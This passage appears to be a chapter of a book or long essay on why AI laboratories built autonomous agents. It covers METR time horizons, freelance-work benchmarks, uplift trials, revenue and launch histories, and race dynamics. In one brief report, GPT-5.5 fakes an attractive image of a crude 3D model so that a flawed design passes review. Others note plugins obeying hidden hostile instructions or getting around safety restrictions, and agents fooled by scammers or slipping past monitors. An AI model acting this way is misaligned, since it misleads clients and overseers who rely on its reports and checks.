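METR, which built some of the first simple agents in order to test them, publishes the best-known measure of how much an agent can do without help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed grading each task by how long it takes a person, then finding the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

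METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is an average of the times of the people who succeeded. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

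P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is five hours and β is 1. The agent then succeeds on 83 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of twenty-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80 per cent reliability is an hour and a quarter, and at 99 per cent it is three minutes. An agent that can do half a day's work on a good run may therefore be trustworthy without supervision for only a few minutes.

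The horizon measures difficulty, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can run alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. The people METR times are also new to the work, so they are more like new contractors than employees who know the project. An agent's failures also tend to fall on particular tasks. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that could tell these groups apart could let the agent do the first group unsupervised and give the second to people.

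In METR's original data, horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled that the longest measured horizon in January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and that she had guessed 24 hours for the end of the year. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was then about 12 hours, though with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. METR was running out of hard tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest, and it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

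Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the series in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The update also included work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was still rated "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

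Outside statisticians have mostly confirmed the trend but doubted the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the machines. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains.

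Inside the laboratories, agents need more help than the METR series might suggest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates for its own research work. In October 2026, agents finished, without anyone intervening, 46 per cent of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For jobs of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

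Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google to criticise forecasts based on the METR series. One such forecast gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability for September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap is partly because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a real job may include a vague request or a colleague who changes her mind. But performance on real jobs is the relevant measure for anyone deciding whether to remove an approval step. Even so, the share of jobs that OpenAI's agents finished without help at least doubled in seven months.

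### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on freelance projects with real economic value. According to The Decoder, the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. They included a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone and a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. Human judges compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which they judge its work to be at least as good.

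In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent less than eight months later. The testers gave the agents up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise each draft. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

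An agent's reliability affects the price of its work. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, a quarter of the average freelancer's fee. If it spent the full amount every time and got 15.8 per cent of projects right, each success would cost about $950, more than hiring the freelancer. At 41.3 per cent and the same budget, each success would cost about $360. Neither figure includes paying someone to check which projects were done right.

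That sorting is difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. It had matched the human judges overall on older models, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 per cent. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. An AI judge that can't operate the design software properly won't catch this. An AI reviewer tends to have the same weaknesses as the AI worker, so a firm can't always save money by replacing its human reviewer with another model.

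The freelance results also don't follow METR's curve. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and they failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. A manager deciding which jobs to leave unattended therefore can't just pick the short ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

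### People working with AI

METR also tested the arrangement that advocates of tools prefer, in which a person stays in charge and uses AI for help. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The programmers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20 per cent. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they spent part of their time reading code they then threw away.

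This is a good measurement of how much time a person in the loop can add. The AI had less context on the projects than the programmers did, and checking its work could take them longer than doing the work themselves. But the measurement applies only to experts using early-2025 tools.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. AI now cut those ten programmers' time by an estimated 18 per cent and the newcomers' time by 4 per cent, but both confidence intervals included a small slowdown.

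METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because programmers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to join the study at $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Others had trouble reporting their hours because they did something else while an agent was running. That also weakens the simplest use of Amdahl's law, since a person who is multitasking isn't waiting for the agent.

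METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that people couldn't choose what to submit. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make an AI training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. This pilot shows that a better model can save a lot of human time while a person remains involved, though it compares only two models and doesn't show how people would do without AI.

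### What companies report

If removing people from the loop saves so much, the savings should eventually appear in companies' accounts. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Thirty-seven per cent said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Only about 6 per cent credited it with at least 5 per cent of profit and called its effect significant.

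Individuals were much more positive, with 80 per cent saying AI had made them more productive. This is consistent with employees getting the benefit while companies hadn't reorganised the work, as with the bookkeeper's easier afternoons. But the survey answers can't prove it, because the programmers in METR's first trial also felt more productive when they were slower.

Companies have expanded their use of agents without waiting for profits. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share using agents on a large scale in at least one part of the business rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22 per cent. Chatbots were still more common across whole organisations, at 47 per cent compared with about 20 per cent for agents. About a fifth of respondents said the running costs of AI had limited their use of it. Anthropic (2026) found that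 coding work was still moving from conversations in which Claude helps a person to more automated workflows.

Firms have replaced fewer people than they planned to. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32 per cent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but 14 per cent reported a reduction a year later. So firms may be investing in agents because they expect to save on wages, but the wages saved so far can't explain much of that investment.

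### Whether the market wants automation

Gwern treated the demand for agents as a fact about what people want. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, disputed this kind of reasoning in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He argued that machines that imitate people tend to replace them, while machines that do things people can't tend to make human work more valuable. Workers whom a machine can replace lose the power to bargain for a share of the gains.

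Brynjolfsson also thought that replacing people limits how much a society can gain. If an inventor in ancient Greece had built machines to do every job that existed then, such as tending sheep and making pots, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement since then came from doing new things.

He thought researchers, executives and governments each had reasons to favour replacement too much. Researchers like to aim at human performance because it is a clear target. Executives find it easier to swap a machine for a person than to redesign the work around both. Governments tax wages more heavily than capital. In the United States, the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

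In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective tax was more than 25 per cent on labour and about 5 per cent on equipment and software. Suppose a job costs $100 in labour or $110 in software before tax, and both taxes are simple surcharges. The firm would pay $125 for the worker or $115.50 for the software. It would save $9.50 by buying the software, even though the software uses $10 more of the economy's resources. Higher wages also encourage firms to automate, because replacing a better-paid worker saves more.

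Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied to Brynjolfsson in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating a task can also help workers. London's taxi drivers spent years memorising the streets, and then navigation software took over that skill. This weakened the drivers' advantage but let many more people drive for a living. The objection is fair, but the software was a tool like Google Maps, which left the driving to people. Taking over a skill is different from acting without approval, and economists who write about automation usually mean the first.

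The best evidence that a tool can raise productivity comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support workers, some of whom received AI-suggested replies that they were free to ignore. Those who received them resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour, and the newest and least skilled resolved 34 per cent more. They gained because the system passed on what the best workers did, whereas METR's expert programmers had much less to learn from their AI.

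In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) place more of the blame on computer science. They accept that economic incentives favour automation but think the field's culture does too, and that research on cooperation between people and AI has suffered. The leading measurements, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons, fit this complaint. Both score an agent working alone, so a laboratory that made its model easier to supervise would gain nothing on either.

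Unger and Narayanan propose systems that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps in a form that people can use. They ask readers to imagine a world without open-source software, where coding agents learned to produce finished programs that nobody could read. Programmers could only accept or reject the result. Because real agents write ordinary code, programmers can inspect it and change a line. Most professions have no comparable public record of how people do the work, so developers would have to collect one for law or medicine. Unger and Narayanan also want agents to respond quickly enough for a conversation, because a person who waits 20 minutes for every answer is delegating the work even if she doesn't want to.

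These proposals would reduce the approval time that Gwern took as given. In the ten-hour job, the manager needed half an hour to approve the work. If clearer output let her check it equally well in five minutes, the job would take about 0.18 hours. That is 56 times faster than the original, compared with 17 times before and 105 with no approval at all. A trading firm would still want the extra speed from removing approval, but a travel agency would probably lose very little by keeping it.

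## Product plans and competition between laboratories

Investors were funding agents before any did the work well enough to save a firm money. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, a San Francisco start-up called Adept announced $65 million in funding to train a model that would use all the software people use. Its chief executive, David Luan, had headed engineering at OpenAI and then led Google's large-model programme. His co-founders Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar had helped invent the Transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3. The three had built bigger and bigger models at Google and had come to see the models' inability to do anything but write as a major limitation. Luan said that "true general intelligence requires Transformers that can act". One of Adept's investors was Karpathy, whose web-clicking agents had failed at OpenAI about five years earlier.

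The Decoder quotes Adept's founders as saying that the clearest way to think of general intelligence is as a system that can do anything a person can do in front of a computer. By that standard, GPT-3 was incomplete despite its broad knowledge. Adept also promised to put people "in the driver's seat", and its investor Greylock called the plan a "human-centric path" to general intelligence. Engelbart's followers talked about augmentation in the same way, although Adept intended its product to operate the computer for the user.

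In *Import AI 293*, Clark (2022) described Adept as "one bet" on how to make large models useful. That July, in *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta*, Kahn (2022) described a race among new companies to build more useful digital assistants. Companies were therefore competing to build agents before ChatGPT had shown how many customers wanted a system that only answered questions.

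Adept raised about $420 million in total, according to *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a podcast interview with Luan. The company demonstrated a model that operated software from typed requests, but it never had a widely used product. In June 2024, Amazon hired Luan and several of his colleagues and licensed Adept's technology. Claude Code later succeeded with much the same idea and a far better model.

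### Plugins

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (March 2023) described the limits of language models in almost the same terms. It explained that a model can only emit text, which may contain useful instructions, but "to actually follow these instructions you need another process". OpenAI treated this limit as a shortcoming and offered plugins as the remedy, whereas Karnofsky would have counted it as the main safety feature of such a model.

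The first outside partners included Expedia, KAYAK, OpenTable and the grocery service Instacart. ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* describes a demonstration in which ChatGPT found a recipe, added the ingredients to an Instacart order, and sent the user to Instacart's site to pay. It also quotes The Verge, which wrote that Microsoft's new Bing could tell people about flights and hotels, while ChatGPT "could help you book it".

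According to OpenAI, users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's launch. They may well have been asking for web search and a calculator, but they showed much less interest in ordering groceries through a chatbot. Altman reportedly told developers within a few months that most plugins, apart from browsing, hadn't found a market, and OpenAI withdrew plugins in the spring of 2024. OpenAI kept working on agents, though a company led only by its customers might have concluded that they wanted a better tool.

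### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 Bloomberg obtained a five-level scale that OpenAI had shared with its staff. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* reproduces the scale, and the right-hand column below shows how Karnofsky's definition of a tool applies to each level.

| Level | OpenAI's description | Could a tool reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Yes |
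| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Yes |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | No, by definition |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Yes, as AlphaFold does |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | No |

An AI laboratory could go straight from reasoners to innovators by building systems that give scientists better and better advice and leave the experiments to them. OpenAI instead placed agents third, between reasoners and innovators, which made acting a required stage on the way to discovery. On this scale, a company whose systems gave excellent advice but did not act would remain at level 2.

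*Levels of AGI*, the 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues that set out Google DeepMind's scale for AI capability, has a second scale for autonomy, which runs from "AI as a Tool" to "AI as an Agent". It treats the choice of how much autonomy to give a system as separate from the system's capability, whereas OpenAI combined the two in a single scale. Axios wrote that neither company's scale raised the possibility of a system acting on its own initiative, which is fair to OpenAI but not to DeepMind.

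That summer, OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2. OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in September, and Altman said that month that level 2 would make level 3 possible relatively quickly.

### The launches

Anthropic released "computer use" in October 2024. Developers could send Claude 3.5 Sonnet screenshots, and it would reply with mouse movements, clicks and typing. It completed 14.9 per cent of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer jobs, compared with 7.8 per cent for the next-best system and more than 70 per cent for people. Anthropic called the feature error-prone, and during the recording of one demonstration Claude left the coding task and opened photographs of Yellowstone National Park. The company said it was releasing the feature early to get feedback.

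OpenAI's Operator followed in January 2025, for Americans paying $200 a month, and scored 38.1 per cent on the same test. It could fill a shopping basket but returned control of the browser to the user for passwords and card numbers. Chu told Sequoia Capital that Operator was worse than Deep Research at reading long articles. The two teams combined their products in ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, which could also make slides and spreadsheets. One job ran for 28 minutes and another for an hour. Fulford said the team had described the project inside OpenAI as the minimum they could ship.

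Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which began as a tool for its own engineers, in February 2025. The program works in a programmer's command line, where it reads and edits files and runs tests. OpenAI released a similar program, Codex CLI, in April, and in May it released a version of Codex that ran several jobs at once on OpenAI's computers.

| Kind of agent | First large laboratory | Rivals |
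|---|---|---|
| Operates a browser or desktop | Anthropic, 22 October 2024 | Google's Project Mariner after 7 weeks; OpenAI's Operator after 13 |
| Writes research reports | Google, 11 December 2024 | OpenAI after 8 weeks, also under the name Deep Research |
| Writes code from the command line | Anthropic, 24 February 2025 | OpenAI after 7 weeks; Google after 17 |

By 2026 the companies were selling agents for entire categories of work. Programmers could now delegate work on a large codebase to Anthropic's Claude Code as well as use it interactively. Cowork, which Anthropic released that January, applied Claude Code's methods to ordinary office files. Sacra, which researches private companies, also lists Claude Managed Agents, a service for developers, and Claude Security, a test product that looks for weaknesses in a customer's code and proposes repairs.

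### How a plan becomes a pressure

A product roadmap affects a laboratory long before the product exists, because it determines what people work on. OpenAI's announcement of plugins lists Isa Fulford and Ilge Akkaya as contributors. Akkaya later worked on o1, and Fulford worked on Deep Research and ChatGPT agent. People who spend years on the same problem are more likely to respond to a disappointing product by trying again than by changing plans.

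Tests have a similar effect. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 programming problems from real projects, partly because its safety framework treated models' ability to act autonomously as a danger and required the company to measure it. Within months, laboratories were leading their launch announcements with their scores. Safety staff could treat a high score as a warning while the company used it to impress customers, and a research team that raised the score would usually get credit.

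Practice environments cost much more than tests. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments within a year, and start-ups such as Mechanize were recruiting software engineers to build them. A company that switched to selling only answers would have little use for an imitation of an airline's booking site, so each such purchase raises the cost of switching.

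PitchBook (2026) calculated that investors who valued Anthropic at $965 billion were assuming revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. At $20 a month, a chatbot would need more than 1.4 billion paying subscribers to bring in even the lower figure. A company could charge businesses more than that for a tool, but as the bookkeeper's case suggests, it is easier to charge a high price for replacing paid work than for making it easier.

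### What agents earn

Claude Code is the best evidence that customers will pay for agents. According to the investment firm Inter Capital, its annualised revenue (a recent month's sales times twelve) passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Anthropic put its total annualised revenue that February at $14 billion, so Claude Code accounted for about 18 per cent. Agents' share was larger, because other companies also pay by the token to run their own coding agents on Claude.

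R&D World reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $47 billion in late May, mainly because of business customers and Claude Code. It attributes part of the increase to a fashion for measuring firms by how much AI they used, which critics called "tokenmaxxing" and said was nearly over. Sales kept growing after May, though more slowly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, compared with $11.6 billion in the second. In the third quarter of 2025 it had taken in only $1.4 billion. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million in twelve months.

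These totals come from Anthropic's filings for its public share offering, and they include chatbots and every other use of the models. Although they can't show what customers would have spent on equally good tools, they show how much money the plan now has to bring in. Anthropic made an operating loss in that quarter, partly because it rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than renting years ahead. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

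OpenAI made most of its early money from people who paid to chat. Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. He pointed out that revenue also funds more computing, which helps produce better models. Anthropic started from a much smaller base and sold more to businesses of every kind, so agents don't fully explain its faster growth. But the comparison still gave OpenAI a strong reason to sell more coding agents.

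However, agents were earning almost nothing when Luan founded Adept and when OpenAI wrote its five levels. Revenue therefore explains why companies expanded their agent programmes in 2025 and 2026 much better than why they started them.

### Laboratories as their own customers

A laboratory that builds a good coding agent can use it to build the next one, so the agent might be worth the cost even if nobody outside the laboratory bought it.

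Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week study that METR conducted at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

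The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines results from many tests. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

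METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed, the simplest reading is that it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without that help. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing for another year.

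Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from speeding up other developers. The public therefore has METR's judgment but little evidence to test it against. The redactions also suggest that Anthropic takes the competition seriously, since a company that expected no rival to benefit would have had less reason to redact.

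Producing more code doesn't necessarily make research faster. Thomas Kwa of METR used Anthropic's figures for the code it produced in spring 2026 to estimate how much faster its researchers were working, and some of his colleagues disagreed with the result. One reader said that his own team could now test many more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Amdahl's law also limits the gain. If researchers spend half their time on non-coding work that AI can't help with, instant coding would only double their speed.

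Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI's help doubles the pace of progress. The company's statements about it changed quickly in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report relied on a staff survey that proved very little. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just under 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that July's models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

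On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The safety document for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that the model probably hadn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since the safety document was about a single model and the claim to investors was about where the research is heading. Anthropic had some reason to overstate how fast its research was speeding up, because investors may like to hear it, but a company can also face lawsuits over false statements in such a filing.

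A very good tool would also speed up research, but a researcher using one couldn't start and check thirty experiments overnight. Research is therefore one of the jobs that gain the most from removing the person, and the laboratories are unusually able to do this because they own the models, write the environments and employ the people who check the work.

### How the plans dealt with risk

OpenAI limited its own plugins at launch because its testers had found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions or obey hostile instructions hidden in the text they received. Its browsing plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms, and its code-running plugin had no internet access. This kept the two plugins close to passive tools. OpenAI's Operator, which could fill in forms, followed 22 months later.

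In December 2023 Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal, Miles Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They treated agency as a matter of degree, measured by how well a system can reach complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. They proposed seven practices for the companies that build and deploy such systems and the people who use them. OpenAI followed several of these practices in ChatGPT agent, which it released 19 months later.

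| Practice proposed in 2023 | ChatGPT agent in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Require approval for important actions | Asks before a destructive action or a login |
| Let people see what the agent is doing | Shows the user its screen as it works |
| Monitor it automatically | A second system watches for suspicious websites and stops the job |
| Keep it easy to interrupt | The user can redirect it or take over its computer |
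| Test whether it suits the task | OpenAI kept the range of tasks open |

The last row is the weak one. Shavit and colleagues wanted somebody to establish that an agent was reliable enough for a job before using it there. Fulford told Sequoia Capital that her team had deliberately left the product open-ended because they were excited to see what people would do with it. Nobody can test a product for uses nobody has thought of yet. General-purpose chatbots have the same problem, but their unexpected uses produce only text.

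Chu said that scammers could sometimes fool the model and that it was sometimes "a bit too overeager" to finish the job. He compared the monitoring system to antivirus software and said it couldn't catch everything. OpenAI also ruled out some high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers. These safeguards are better than nothing, and Horvitz would have recognised the principle of asking the user first when a mistake would be serious. Together they give the user about as much control as an employer has over a new assistant.

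Restrictions of this kind tend to loosen. When OpenAI released its cloud version of Codex in May 2025, the agent had no internet access while it worked. Eighteen days later, OpenAI let users turn access on. In 2025 every job still began with a user's request, but Fulford expected future agents to do things "without you having to even ask in the first place". Shavit and colleagues had given a reason to expect such changes when they warned of "adoption races", in which firms and governments take up agents before anyone has properly checked them because their competitors might do so first.

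### Copying or readiness

Rival launches in 2024 and 2025 came close together, and two companies even used the same name for the same kind of product. Despite the appearance of copying, OpenAI must have been working on Operator long before Anthropic showed its version. Seven weeks is too short to build a computer-using model from nothing, and Chu's team had needed two or three years just to get a model to cope with basic web pages.

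The laboratories also read the same papers, hired from one another and ran the same tests, and their models became good enough to click through a website at about the same time. Companies in that position would probably release similar products within a few months of each other even if they ignored their competitors. Adept's history fits this explanation, since in 2022 the company had the idea, the money and the people and lacked only a good enough model.

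Firms released agents before the technology was reliable, though, so technical progress alone doesn't explain their timing. Anthropic released computer use when it failed six times out of seven. Getting early feedback and being first are both good reasons to release a product in that state, and an outsider can't tell how much each one counted.

Chatbots are a clearer case of a rival changing when a laboratory released a product. Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021 but kept it from the general public. It then announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Competition explains the timing, since the technology had been ready for some time. Competition may have had a similar effect on agents, particularly when OpenAI followed Claude Code with its own coding agent, but no laboratory is known to have held back a finished agent.

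A company can also race against a rival that hasn't launched anything. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 on a pitch in which Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". People who believe this will hurry regardless of what their competitors release, so the order of launches can't show whether competition influenced them. Finding out would require internal schedules from before and after a rival's announcement. The launch dates do rule out the simplest explanation, that one laboratory had the idea of building agents and the others were forced to follow.

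The belief seems to have lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October 2026 filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Such filings list everything that could go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so the warning may overstate what Anthropic's executives believe. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR was still at the company measuring the acceleration in its AI development on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging AI developers to improve their models more slowly.

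## Why people who knew the warnings built agents

Amodei had known about the case for passive machines for 15 years when he published that essay. He was on the 2011 call in which, according to the transcript by Karnofsky and Tallinn, Karnofsky suggested that a computer could report the effects of possible actions instead of acting. Ten years later he co-founded Anthropic, which now sells some of the most capable agents.

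Founders of the other two leading laboratories had also heard warnings. Legg co-founded DeepMind after Yudkowsky made an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel, according to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, Legg called AI "my number 1 risk for this century". Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he co-founded OpenAI that December.

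A person can fear advanced AI without thinking that a tool would be safer. In *The OpenAI Mission*, a 2019 post, OpenAI co-founders Brockman and Sutskever worried about a machine pursuing badly specified goals, about malicious users, and about an economy that grows out of control without improving anyone's life. They wanted to deal with these dangers before anyone created AGI. Yet they defined AGI as "automated systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and asked readers to imagine it working with minimal human input. A machine that left every action to a person would hardly have met that definition. Anyone who accepted Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky would also have expected a tool to add little safety.

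Karnofsky's career took a similar turn. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had come to take the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. The following year Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he ran, recommended $30 million for OpenAI, and he joined OpenAI's board. In early 2025 he went to work on safety planning at Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. The best-known advocate of tools had chosen to work on the risks from inside a company that builds agents, though that doesn't mean he thinks agents are safe.

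### Four justifications

Altman gave the most common reason for building dangerous technology in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Anthropic gives a similar reason in its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the company's work as a bet that it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

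Whether the bet is a good one depends on three quantities. Let q be the chance that the careful company ends up leading, d the amount by which its leadership would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and s the amount that its entry adds to the risk by speeding everyone up. Joining the race then makes the world safer only if

q × d > s

Suppose careful leadership would cut the risk by 10 percentage points and each new company adds 4. A founder who thinks he has an even chance of leading expects to cut the risk by 5 points while adding 4, so he joins. If three founders reason this way and join, only one can lead, so together they cut the risk by at most 10 points while adding 12. This can happen without any of them being reckless, if each slightly overestimates his chance of leading.

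Bengio thinks the real companies are in this position. In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he writes that each American company believes it must build such AI before the others because it alone would use the technology morally. The companies also say that China must not build it first. He rejects both arguments because he sees no sign that any company or either country is ready to build it safely.

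A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* defended the older plan, for a small team to build a Friendly AI, on the ground that every alternative looked worse. If somebody will build superintelligence whatever happens, critics have to offer a better plan, not just list this one's faults. That is fair, and it shifts the disagreement to whether people can stop or delay the technology. But accepting this argument only gives a company a reason to lead. To justify building agents, the company also has to believe that it can't keep its lead by selling tools, which depends on commercial pressures and on how much agents speed up its research.

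Another justification is that researchers can't make agents safe without agents to study. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that it is hard to make progress on them "without access to such AIs". This argument has some merit, because researchers could have studied ChatGPT for years without learning how a thousand agents divide up a job.

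However, research needs only a limited number of agents in a closed laboratory, so it can't justify selling them to millions of people. A company may answer that customers find failures that its own tests miss, which is partly why Anthropic released computer use early. But customers and anyone else the agent deals with then bear some of the experiment's risk. Laboratories aren't necessarily safe either. Nakano and colleagues warned in 2021 that web access could be dangerous even during training, and the most serious incident of 2026 began in a test.

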